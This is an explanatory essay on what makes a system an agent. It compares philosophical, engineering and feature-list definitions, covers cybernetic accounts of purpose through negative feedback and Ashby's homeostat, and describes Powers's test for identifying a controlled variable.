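# What makes a system an agent: definitions from feedback and boundaries, and tests for AI systems

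## What do people mean when they call a system an agent?

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that acts. Chemists use the word for a substance that causes a reaction, economists for a person or firm that makes decisions, and philosophers for a being that does things rather than merely having things happen to it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's first indexed use in artificial intelligence (AI) to a 1973 paper on the "actor", a program that performs its role when cued. In the past few years, companies have applied the word to products built on large language models, which are programs trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing. These uses share little beyond the idea of having effects, which everything has. To distinguish agents from systems that merely have effects, we first need a definition,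 and then we need to know whether any definition yields a test that someone could run on a given machine.

The *system* is the thing under study, and its *environment* is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects. The *boundary* separates the parts or variables that belong to the system from those that belong to its environment. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system has received so far to what it does next. A *goal* is a state of affairs that the system's behaviour is supposed to bring about or preserve, though much of the difficulty lies in saying what "supposed" means.

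Some examples make the definitions easier to compare. A falling stone drops about five metres in its first second, pushes air aside and dents the ground. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches a heater on below 19 and off above 21, and that rule is its whole policy. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles to a random new heading and swims again. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar. A Go-playing program reads the position on a 19-by-19 board, estimates which moves are most likely to lead to a win, and plays one of them.

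The fifth case is a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that the results of its actions return to it as input. To repair a faulty program, the agent opens the file, edits it, runs the tests, receives the error message and edits again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model coupled to a *harness*, the surrounding software that gives the model observations, carries out its actions, stores its state and checks its work.

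### The demanding definition

Philosophers of action usually start from persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963) with what it calls the standard conception, on which every other kind of action derives from intentional action. Suppose someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. These are two descriptions of one event. The person alerted the burglar unintentionally, but it is still something they did, because the same event is intentional when described as turning on the light. A sneeze is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description.

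Davidson's work is also the basis for the standard theory of action, a causal account on which an event is an intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states make the action reasonable from the agent's own point of view, such as a desire for light and a belief that the switch will provide it. The phrase "in the right way" rules out accidents. Suppose a waiter wants to drop a tray, and the thought makes his hands shake so badly that the tray falls. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the tray intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks it as the theory's most serious problem. On this theory, an agent is a being organised so that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause suitable movements in the right way.

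The theory easily excludes the stone and the thermostat. It also excludes the bacterium, which seems too strict, since the bacterium does seem to be doing something when it swims up a sugar gradient. In 1982 Davidson went further and argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains the reasoning. To believe something is to take an attitude to a content that may be true or false. That requires the concepts of truth and falsity, which come with communicating with other speakers. On this view, neither a dog fetching a stick nor the Go program is an agent. The language-model agent produces fluent sentences, but these alone do not show that it grasps what would make them true. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on a separate and very old dispute about what it takes for an internal state to have content.

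Defenders of the theory can relax its requirements. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff hold that ascribing such states to animals is justified wherever doing so best explains their behaviour. Kim Sterelny's work shows that this condition is hard to apply, because drives, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which ascribing beliefs is appropriate whenever it helps to predict behaviour, sets an even weaker condition, which most proponents of the theory would not accept.

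The better defence is to limit the theory to one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and allow for simpler kinds that need no mental representation. The bacterium is then no longer a counterexample. But the limited theory also no longer explains where agency begins, which we need to know to decide whether a thermostat or a program is an agent.

### The permissive definition

Engineers needed a word for whatever they were building, and they used "agent" much more loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, the parts that produce its effects. This definition requires neither beliefs nor goals.

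The thermostat, the bacterium, the Go program and the language-model agent all meet this definition, but so do many other things. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent, including one that reads a list of hours worked and prints the payroll. Even the stone can qualify if we say that its surface "registers" air resistance, its speed changes accordingly, and its weight is the effector with which it dents the ground. That reading is silly, but the definition allows it because it requires only that something *can* be viewed in this way.

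Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and everything else. Their definition works well for framing a design problem in terms of what the machine receives and what it can do, but it is a mistake to use it as a test of whether a system is an agent.

Recent works still use the word loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, introduces agents as entities that act in the world, then adds that they should adapt to achieve their goals better. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. A language model that translates one sentence and then stops is an agent in that sense. The paper notes that the terminology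 has not converged and that other writers require tools, planning, or some control over the order in which steps run.

### Definitions by list of features

A third approach, between these poles, lists the features that agents have. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995) gave the best-known list. As Bent reports it, their weak notion of agency has four parts: autonomy, social ability (interacting with other agents), reactivity (perceiving the environment and responding in good time), and proactiveness (taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal). Their stronger notion adds human-like attributes such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, which brings it closer to the philosophers' view. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) still uses the four weak features to describe what a language-model agent typically has. They do not fit the five cases well, though. A Go program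 that communicates with nobody lacks social ability, but that seems a poor reason to deny that it pursues a win.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of an autonomous agent that would exclude a payroll program. They define it as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in such a way that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as it is typed may qualify.

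Requiring that actions feed back into later sensing improves on the textbook definition because it excludes the stone without appealing to mental states. It also admits the thermostat along with the bacterium, and Franklin and Graesser accept both, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes. But they say that every agent, by their definition, is goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. Since a thermostat can fairly be described as simply acting in response to its environment, it is harder for them to count it as an agent than they suggest.

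Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) proposed a shorter list, which Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarise as interactivity (the system and its environment affect each other), autonomy (it works without direct external control) and adaptability (it learns from past interactions and refines its behaviour). Wissuchek and Zschech consider the absence of goals a gap, since people build artificial systems for purposes, and they add *normativity*, the condition that a system's activity can succeed or fail by some standard. Oddly, a Go program stops being an agent by Floridi and Sanders's list when its designers finish training it and freeze its parameters, because it no longer learns, even though it plays better than it ever did.

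The definitions of 2025 and 2026 respond to the flood of products that carry the label. Bent opens with two papers from one AI conference, both about "agents". In one of them the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions; in the other they learn by trial and error to play hide-and-seek. Bent's remedy is a minimum of three requirements:

- The system must have an active and measurable effect on its environment, one that lasts and that others can observe.
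- Its behaviour must be goal-directed, with goals that adapt to circumstances and with planning over several steps.
- It must have state awareness: it keeps an up-to-date representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Simple chatbots and classifiers do not meet Bent's three minimum requirements. A language model with tools is an edge case whose status depends on the implementation. Bent grades the systems that do meet the requirements on five further dimensions. The requirements are clearly stated, but Bent's examples make it less clear how to apply them. Bent rejects static expert systems (programs that apply a fixed store of rules) partly because they do not learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements. Yet Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent while describing it as unable to improve with experience.

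*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, lists five elements of agency: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and affective-conative inference. A system must have all five, at least in part, to be an agent, however capable it is. Affective-conative inference means weighing what matters in the current situation given the system's commitments. The name comes from the psychology of feeling and striving, but Ferreira does not claim that the system feels anything. A thermostat does not qualify because its threshold is fixed, nothing in it assesses the situation, and its response is wired in.

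The weak point in Ferreira's definition is the phrase "at least in part". A slightly better thermostat might shift its threshold according to the hour and the price of electricity. Whoever applies the definition has to judge whether that thermostat is partly assessing what matters or just following a longer rule.

The table below applies five of the definitions to the five cases. Entries marked "Stated" are the authors' own verdicts; the others apply the wording of the definition.

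| Case | Standard theory (Davidson's version) | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Bent | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | Yes, if someone insists | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes (stated) | No: fixed target, no planning | No (stated) |
| Bacterium | No | Yes | Yes (stated) | No: no planning | Unclear: does it assess anything? |
| Go program | No: no language | Yes | Yes, while a game lasts | Unclear: it plans, but towards one fixed target | Yes (stated, for a program that plays itself) |
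| Language-model agent | Disputed | Yes | Yes, while it runs | Depends on the implementation (stated) | Yes (stated, for a coding agent) |

Ferreira agrees with Franklin and Graesser on the facts about the thermostat but not on whether it is an agent, because their definitions require different features. Floridi and Sanders require learning, Franklin and Graesser treat it as optional, and Bent treats it as a matter of degree. Bent requires planning, which most of the others do not mention.

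Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses a different criterion. Foster's agentic systems are persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and they operate in open environments, for which nobody has written a complete model in advance. In Foster's account, they differ from ordinary controllers because they generate a course of action at run time rather than execute a policy that their designers fixed beforehand. Foster concedes that a trained language model is itself a fixed function while it runs, so the distinction depends on whether the designers had to supply a model of the particular task. This would exclude the Go program as well as the thermostat, since the rules of Go are a complete model of its world.

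Even where the lists share a word, its meaning often differs between them. A self-driving car whose owner names the destination is autonomous by Floridi and Sanders's standard, because nobody controls it directly. Ferreira calls it delegated, not autonomous, because the owner set the task and can revoke it. For Foster, an autonomous system decides when to act and does not respond solely to requests, so a car that waits until somebody asks for a ride hardly qualifies. Tomczyk rightly complains that people who define autonomy as a system's ability to change its own states independently seldom say what "independently" means.

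Definitions also disagree about what counts as a "goal". Wissuchek and Zschech say language models show goal-directed behaviour because they optimise their responses to meet defined objectives, which would mean that a chatbot has goals. Bent says a chatbot that only answers the current message has none. Franklin and Graesser require a system to have its "own agenda" but allow a designer to build that agenda in, so "own" excludes little. The lists are useful records of what people notice about agents, but they do not settle disputed cases, because people who disagree about whether a system is an agent can also disagree about what the listed terms mean.

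### What a usable test would have to do

A test of agency has to classify the clear cases correctly. A person planning a journey is an agent and a falling stone is not, and a definition that gets either wrong is not a definition of agency. Tomczyk adds two harder examples of non-agents, a hurricane and a candle flame. Like a bacterium, each is a moving, organised whole that interacts with its surroundings, but hardly anyone would call either an agent. The thermostat is disputed. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reports the common intuition that it is no true agent because it merely reacts, while Franklin and Graesser count it as one. A test may classify the thermostat either way, provided that whoever proposes the test identifies what the bacterium has and the thermostat lacks, or accepts that there is no such thing.

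The test must also use evidence that someone can get. The standard theory does badly here because no instrument detects a belief. Behaviour is easier to record, but the record can mislead. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* gives the example of the best poker player at the table, who loses on a run of bad cards and would have won with others. Whether a system is an agent depends partly on what it would have done under different conditions, and a log of a single run doesn't contain that. A tester therefore has to vary the conditions or look inside the machine. Outsiders can often vary the conditions for a commercial language model, but they can rarely look inside it.

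Finally, the verdict may depend on the environment, but not on choices that the facts leave open, such as whether to "view" the stone's surface as a sensor or where to draw the boundary. Franklin and Graesser observe that a robot with only a camera is no agent in a dark room, and any two testers who examine the same robot in that room will agree. But testers can disagree if they are free to choose the boundary. Guo and colleagues call a system an agent if it perceives, keeps state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback in pursuit of a task, and they exclude a model that someone calls once for a single answer. If one tester draws the boundary around the language model alone, which turns each input into an output and keeps nothing afterwards, and another includes its harness, they would reach opposite verdicts from the same logs of the same repair job without either making a mistake.

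## Does negative feedback make a machine purposeful?

Definitions of agency disagree about the thermostat, which appears to pursue a temperature but only switches a heater on and off. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) proposed that such pursuit is real and that engineers already knew how it works. They analysed purpose as control by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and a goal state drives action that shrinks the gap. This analysis does not require a system to have beliefs or desires, so if it is right, a torpedo can have a purpose in the same sense as a cat.

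*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, traces negative feedback to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. The clock needed a constant water level, which Ktesibios maintained with a float valve much like the one in a modern toilet tank. When the water falls, the float falls with it and opens the valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes.

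The general theory grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. If a plane flies at 100 metres a second and a shell takes ten seconds to arrive, the gunner has to aim a kilometre ahead. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap, in this case between the target and the exploding shells. Arturo Rosenblueth contributed the physiology, having worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps its internal conditions steady.

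### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and his co-authors study an object only from the outside, ignoring its internal structure. Its output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. *Behaviour* is any externally detectable change of the object with respect to its surroundings. Even a falling stone behaves in this sense, so they narrow the class in steps.

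"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for the reaction, even if it stored that energy earlier, and passive when it does not. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls energy that stays outside it, in the moving air.

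Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal"; otherwise it is purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful by this definition. A clock isn't purposeful, even though its maker had a purpose, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final condition. A gun isn't either, since someone can fire it at random just as well as at a target. A roulette wheel is also purposeless, since it is designed to favour no result.

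The definition depends heavily on the words "may be interpreted". "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that the definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose on the grounds that it is useful. Its defence starts from voluntary action. When someone decides to drink from a glass of water, they choose the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain triggers the movement without triggering a purpose. The paper concludes that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not an arbitrary interpretation. That may be so, but the argument relies on our awareness of choosing, and nobody has evidence of such awareness in a torpedo. The paper calls the torpedo purposeful only because its outward behaviour is similar.

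*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* divides purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback. An amplifier that returns part of its output to its input with the same sign has positive feedback, which adds to the signal and corrects nothing. In negative feedback, signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot it. Some purposeful behaviour uses no negative feedback once it has begun. For example, a frog strikes at a fly so fast that no signal from its eye could alter the movement in time. Yet the paper also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to eliminate the class that includes the frog's strike. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that only starts a movement from signals that guide it throughout.

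Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word "teleological", which means directed to an end, only for behaviour that feedback guides throughout. Scientists distrusted the word because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one. Negative feedback does not require this. A torpedo that homes on sound turns because of the sound reaching it now, not because of the later collision.

The last division separates predictive from non-predictive behavior. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse will be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it has to foresee one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. The senses limit what an animal can predict.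 A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, on this account, because smell informs it only about distance. The paper suggests that the nervous systems of rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) applies the same broad classes of behaviour to organisms and machines, although some narrow skills belonged to only one group. For example, no machine at the time could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known animal rolls on wheels.

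### An error-correcting loop in numbers

Suppose a system measures its error, the distance between where it is and where the goal is, and at each step makes a correction equal to *k* times that error. What remains is

error next step = (1 − *k*) × error now.

If the error starts at 10 and *k* is 0.5, the error falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and keeps halving. If *k* is 2.2, each step multiplies the error by −1.2, so the sequence runs 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28. Each change of sign means that the system has overshot the goal. Every correction is in the right direction but too large, so the system ends up further from the goal than it began.

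The loop settles when *k* is between 0 and 2. Below 1, the system approaches from one side, and between 1 and 2 it overshoots by less each time. At exactly 2, the error alternates between 10 and −10 forever. A negative *k* gives positive feedback. At −0.5, for example, the error grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5 without changing sign.

Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that behaves like the run with *k* = 2.2. It steers towards a moving light and overshoots badly when the light shifts. It then corrects harder, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any patients reach past a pencil when they try to pick it up and then oscillate uncontrollably. Rosenblueth immediately recognised this as purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious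 disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

Based on this resemblance, they suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. A similar pattern of swings does not prove a similar mechanism, but the analogy gave physiologists a specific hypothesis to investigate, which most philosophical accounts of purpose have not done.

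Delay can make a moderate correction excessive. *Traffic Dynamics*, a study of how drivers follow one another, found that a driver's acceleration is proportional to how much faster the car ahead was moving than their own about 1.5 seconds earlier. The constant of proportionality was about 0.37 per second, so a driver closing on the car ahead at 2 metres per second slows at about 0.74 metres per second squared, 1.5 seconds later. In theory, a long line of cars becomes unstable when the delay times this constant exceeds 0.5. Here the product is about 0.56, so ordinary driving is on the verge of instability.

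The same arithmetic shows how the amoeba differs from the cat. Suppose the target moves 3 units further away at every step and *k* is 0.5. If the pursuer reacts only to its present error, as the amoeba does, the error goes from 10 to 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25. It never falls below 6, because at that distance the pursuer moves 3 units per step, the same as the target. If the pursuer predicts the target's next 3 units and adds them to its own correction, as the cat does, the error goes from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, just as it would if the target were standing still.

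### Ashby's homeostat

In all these examples someone has fixed *k* in advance. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted a machine that could find a workable setting on its own. He completed one in 1948 and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He named it the homeostat after Cannon's term *homeostasis*, the body's maintenance of steady internal conditions.

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet. The position of each magnet set the current its unit sent to the others, so a push on one magnet disturbed all four. Depending on the connection settings, the magnets either returned to the centre or swung to their limits. When a magnet stayed too far from the centre, a stepping switch in its unit moved to its next position and replaced the connection settings with others Ashby had chosen at random. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together allowed 390,625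 combinations. The switches kept stepping until the machine reached a combination that held every magnet near the centre.

Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. It requires two loops. The first runs between the system and its environment and corrects errors from moment to moment. The second monitors the *essential variables*, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for an organism to survive. It changes the first loop's parameters only when one of these variables leaves its limits.

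The numerical example shows why this works. Suppose the system also draws a new *k* at random whenever the error exceeds 15 in either direction. With *k* at 2.2, the error reaches −17.28 and triggers a draw. If the new value is 2.4, which is worse, the error becomes 24.2 and triggers another. If that draw gives 0.5, the error falls to 12.1, 6.0 and 3.0, and the system stops drawing. It reached 0.5 only by changing *k* whenever the error exceeded 15, without working out that 0.5 was a good value. If the draws range evenly from −3 to 3, one in three lands in the stable region between 0 and 2, so the search is usually short. It lengthens quickly when many settings have to be right together.

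Ashby's homeostat could recover even after he reversed one of its connections, which turned a correcting loop into a runaway one. An ordinary thermostat with its wires crossed would keep heating a room that was already hot. Ferreira's objection to the thermostat, that its response is wired in, is therefore weaker against the homeostat. However, the builder still set the limits that trigger the homeostat's search.

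Ashby thought of the organism as a mechanism whose basic task is to keep itself alive, and he compared its regulation to keeping a ship's dials within a set range. Nahas objects that keeping the dials in range has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. Some dials, such as a boiler gauge, can matter to the ship's survival, but the objection is true of Ashby's homeostat, which would not have been harmed if all four of its magnets had stayed at their extremes.

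### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 definitions one by one. He argued that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object with others moving around it is behaving. The 1943 paper also never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and almost any state in which an object ends up will satisfy that.

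Nahas reports two of Taylor's counterexamples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, so the breakdown would give it a purpose it lacked while it kept good time. Adding a weight to a roulette wheel would also make the wheel purposeful, because it would then tend towards a particular resting place.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in the same journal that year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that performs it. They described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human or a mechanism with suitable sensors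 and controls.

Whether a person or a mechanism is steering makes very little difference to the man on the road. Either way, he should expect the car to turn when he turns, and he can predict its path better from its goal than from its wiring. The example is good evidence that talk of purpose is useful in describing machines, but weaker evidence about where the purpose lies. When a person is driving, nobody attributes the murderous purpose to the car. If a mechanism takes over the steering, the outward behaviour may stay the same, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism has acquired the driver's purpose. Under Rosenblueth and Wiener's own rule, an observer isn't allowed to look inside to find out.

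The same rule is also a problem for another of Taylor's examples, a compass needle that swings back to north after someone nudges it. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed this as passive behaviour, since the needle supplies no energy, but conceded that it seemed desirable to call it purposeful, with the final resting orientation as its goal. Under the 1943 definition, only active behaviour could be purposeful. Without that restriction, it is hard to see why a cooling cup of coffee would not count as purposeful too. It stands 10 degrees above room temperature, then 5, then 2.5, exactly like the loop with *k* at 0.5. A falling stone also reaches a definite relation in space to another object when it hits the ground, and Aristotle did interpret its fall as directed to its proper place. A definition that includes the stone no longer distinguishes purpose from mere effects.

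The obvious way to exclude these cases is to require negative feedback, but the term needs careful definition. Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that both sides of the dispute had accepted the concept on largely intuitive grounds. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as control in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose what it is doing. The needle arguably fits this description, since swinging it away from north produces a force that pulls it back.

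Ernst von Glasersfeld rejects the comparison in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). He argues that a feedback mechanism responds to the relation between the signal it receives and an internal reference value, whereas the external magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest. In a room at 18 degrees, a thermostat turns the heater on if its dial is set to 20 and leaves it off if the dial is set to 16. A compass has no such setting. This distinction seems right, and it also excludes the coffee and the stone. It requires abandoning the purely external method of 1943, because two devices can return to the same state by the same path while only one of them contains a reference value.

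In a rejoinder printed directly after the reply, Taylor bases his own account on desire and belief, much as the standard theory of action does, though he allows the belief to be tacit. His account excludes the weighted roulette wheel, but it brings back the difficulty of deciding which systems have beliefs.

### The goal object that is not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a correlation with another object or event, and wrote of signals that come from it. But many searches have no such object. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who took up the problem in the late 1950s. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. If there is no mouse, no signal can come from it and the cat can't get closer to it. Yet most people would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse. Nahas finds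 the same difficulty in a 1918 paper by the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whose example is someone hunting for a pin where there is none.

A defender of the feedback account might drop the requirement that the system reaches its goal. That change is necessary anyway, because the overshooting machine and the patient with purpose tremor both miss their goals. But if success no longer identifies the goal, something else has to. The cat's crouching at a hole is consistent with its being after either a mouse or a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

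The usual repair is to say that the cat's goal is a mouse because, if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have pursued it and adjusted to its dodges. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a hungry cat might also have pounced on a bird, and a dog might have frightened the cat away from the mouse. One can add "unless something prevented it", but without an independent list of what counts as prevention, a sleeping cat would count as hunting. Tugby concludes that the obvious versions of the repair either meet counterexamples or become empty, and suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems that is not reducible to statements about their behaviour.

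That conclusion is stronger than the example requires. A system can hold a reference value for something that does not exist, just as a thermostat can stay set to 20 degrees in a room that never reaches that temperature. The cat may compare whatever comes out of the hole with some internal counterpart of a mouse. An investigator would then have to find that reference by opening up the system or, as William Powers later proposed, by disturbing it and seeing which changes it opposes.

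### Whose goal is it?

The 1943 account still explains how a system corrects its errors. It shows how present causes can keep steering a system towards the same end by different routes, why the steering sometimes turns into oscillation, and how a machine can do this without a mind. It does not explain why one state rather than another counts as the goal, or whose goal it is. *The Things We Do* lists the origin of purpose among the questions still open after 1943, and notes that purpose appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only in the phrase "purpose tremor".

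Von Glasersfeld holds that the user always sets an artificial device's goal. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had already noted that a weapon may behave in a way its designer never intended and kill innocent people. Suppose a torpedo that homes on propeller noise circles back towards the ship that fired it. Its behaviour is directed at that ship, whatever the crew wanted, so a loop's target can differ from the purpose people built it for. Yet the torpedo has malfunctioned only by the crew's standard, because its loop is closing the gap to a noisy propeller, as it would with an enemy ship.

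Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas illustrates this with the patient with purpose tremor. The patient is trying to drink, so spilling the water is a failure for him, and he will look for ways around it. A machine with the same widening oscillation fails only relative to a target that somebody else cares about. But the patient's thirst may itself be a reference value in his nervous system. If so, Jonas must explain what makes that value the patient's own, and he looks for the answer in the organism's need to keep itself alive.

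Jonas also held that a pilot who merely follows orders acts as a robot and can be described well enough in terms of feedback. This puts too much weight on where a goal came from. The pilot can refuse the order or ask what it is for, and a person can take up somebody else's goal and come to care about it. A thermostat can do none of these things. If someone turns its dial from 20 degrees to 16, a 20-degree room is now 4 degrees above the setting, and the thermostat holds the new temperature as reliably as it held the old one.

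## Can disturbing a system reveal what it is steering towards?

A thermostat's dial shows its goal, but watching a cat crouch at a mousehole does not settle what the cat is after, because each of its movements changes many things at once. Mindreadings' online demonstration, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, reproduces this problem. The player uses a computer mouse to steer one of three cartoon characters past a stream of doughnuts, but the mouse moves all three, so nobody can tell from the screen alone which character the player is moving on purpose.

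Disturbing a system gives more information than watching it. If something shoves the character a player is steering, the player will bring it back, but the player will probably do nothing about a shove to another character.

### Behaviour as the control of perception

William Powers, a control engineer, based a theory of psychology on this difference. In *Living Control Systems*, he describes a driver opening a car door. Gravity, wind and friction in the hinges also affect how far the door opens, so the driver has to vary the pull to open it to the same angle each time.

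*Perceptual control theory* generalises from such cases. An organism varies its actions to keep its perceptions near internal reference values, using the negative feedback described in the 1943 account. A *controlled variable* is a quantity that a system keeps near a reference value in this way. Powers complained that Wiener's later diagram of the loop labelled the reference value an "input", which led psychologists to mistake it for a stimulus. The theory treats a stimulus as a disturbance to a controlled variable, rather than as something that simply causes a response. In an example from the magazine The Psychologist, a sugary meal disturbs the level of glucose in the blood, which the body is already controlling.

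How well a system controls a variable depends on its *loop gain*, *G*, which is the size of the opposing effect it produces for each unit of error. Suppose the reference value is 0 and a steady push adds 10 units to the variable *v*. The system's action subtracts *G* × *v*, so the variable settles where

*v* = 10 − *G* × *v*, which gives *v* = 10 / (1 + *G*).

The system's action reduces the effect of a disturbance to 1/(1 + *G*) of what it would otherwise have been. At *G* = 49, a push that would have moved the variable by 10 units moves it by only 0.2, because the system's action cancels the other 9.8.

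A loop that corrects more than twice its error at each step runs out of control, and a loop with a gain of 49 would do so if its action jumped at once to each newly calculated value. An error of 10 would call for an action of −490, which would throw the variable to −480. Powers points out that real muscles and motors take time, so the action moves only a fraction of the way to its new value before the error changes. If it moves 1 per cent of the way at each step, the variable goes from 10 to 5.1, 2.65 and 1.43 and settles at 0.2. The fraction multiplied by 1 + *G*, here 0.5, is equivalent to the correction factor *k* in the simple error-correcting loop.

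### The Test for the Controlled Variable

Powers turned this arithmetic into a procedure for finding out what an unfamiliar system controls:

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb that variable, gently enough for the system to be able to oppose the disturbance.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if nothing controlled it.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the guess survives.
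5. Check that the system's own action cancelled the disturbance.
6. Block the system's perception of the variable, and check that the control ends.
7. If the guess fails at any point, revise it and start again.

Suppose a tester opens a window in winter and predicts from the insulation and the outdoor temperature that the room will cool from 20 degrees to 12. It cools only to 19, and the heater runs for longer than before. The tester then seals the thermostat's sensor in a box kept at 20 degrees, and the room cools to 12. The thermostat was controlling the temperature at its sensor, which normally matches that of the room.

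In a 1978 paper, Powers tried a statistical version on people. A practised subject watched a screen showing four short bars of light, called cursors, side by side. Each moved up and down under its own random disturbance, which the subject could sense only by watching the cursor. A single handle moved all four cursors by the same amount, but the first and third moved in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Powers asked the subject to pick any cursor and hold it still.

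To find out which one the subject had picked, he calculated a stability factor for each cursor:

*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

Variance measures how widely a quantity moves around its average. The expected variance is what the handle and the disturbance would produce together if they were unrelated. If each has a variance of 25, the expected variance is 50. If the observed variance is also 50, *S* is 0 and nobody is controlling the cursor. If the observed variance is only 1, the handle must have been cancelling the disturbance almost exactly, and *S* is about −6.

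In Powers's runs with a single cursor, *S* was typically between −4 and −9, so the cursor moved between a fifth and a tenth as far as expected. He reports that subjects did just as well when they chose one of the four cursors to control. For uncontrolled cursors, *S* was between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to 0 over ten minutes. Control ended when Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

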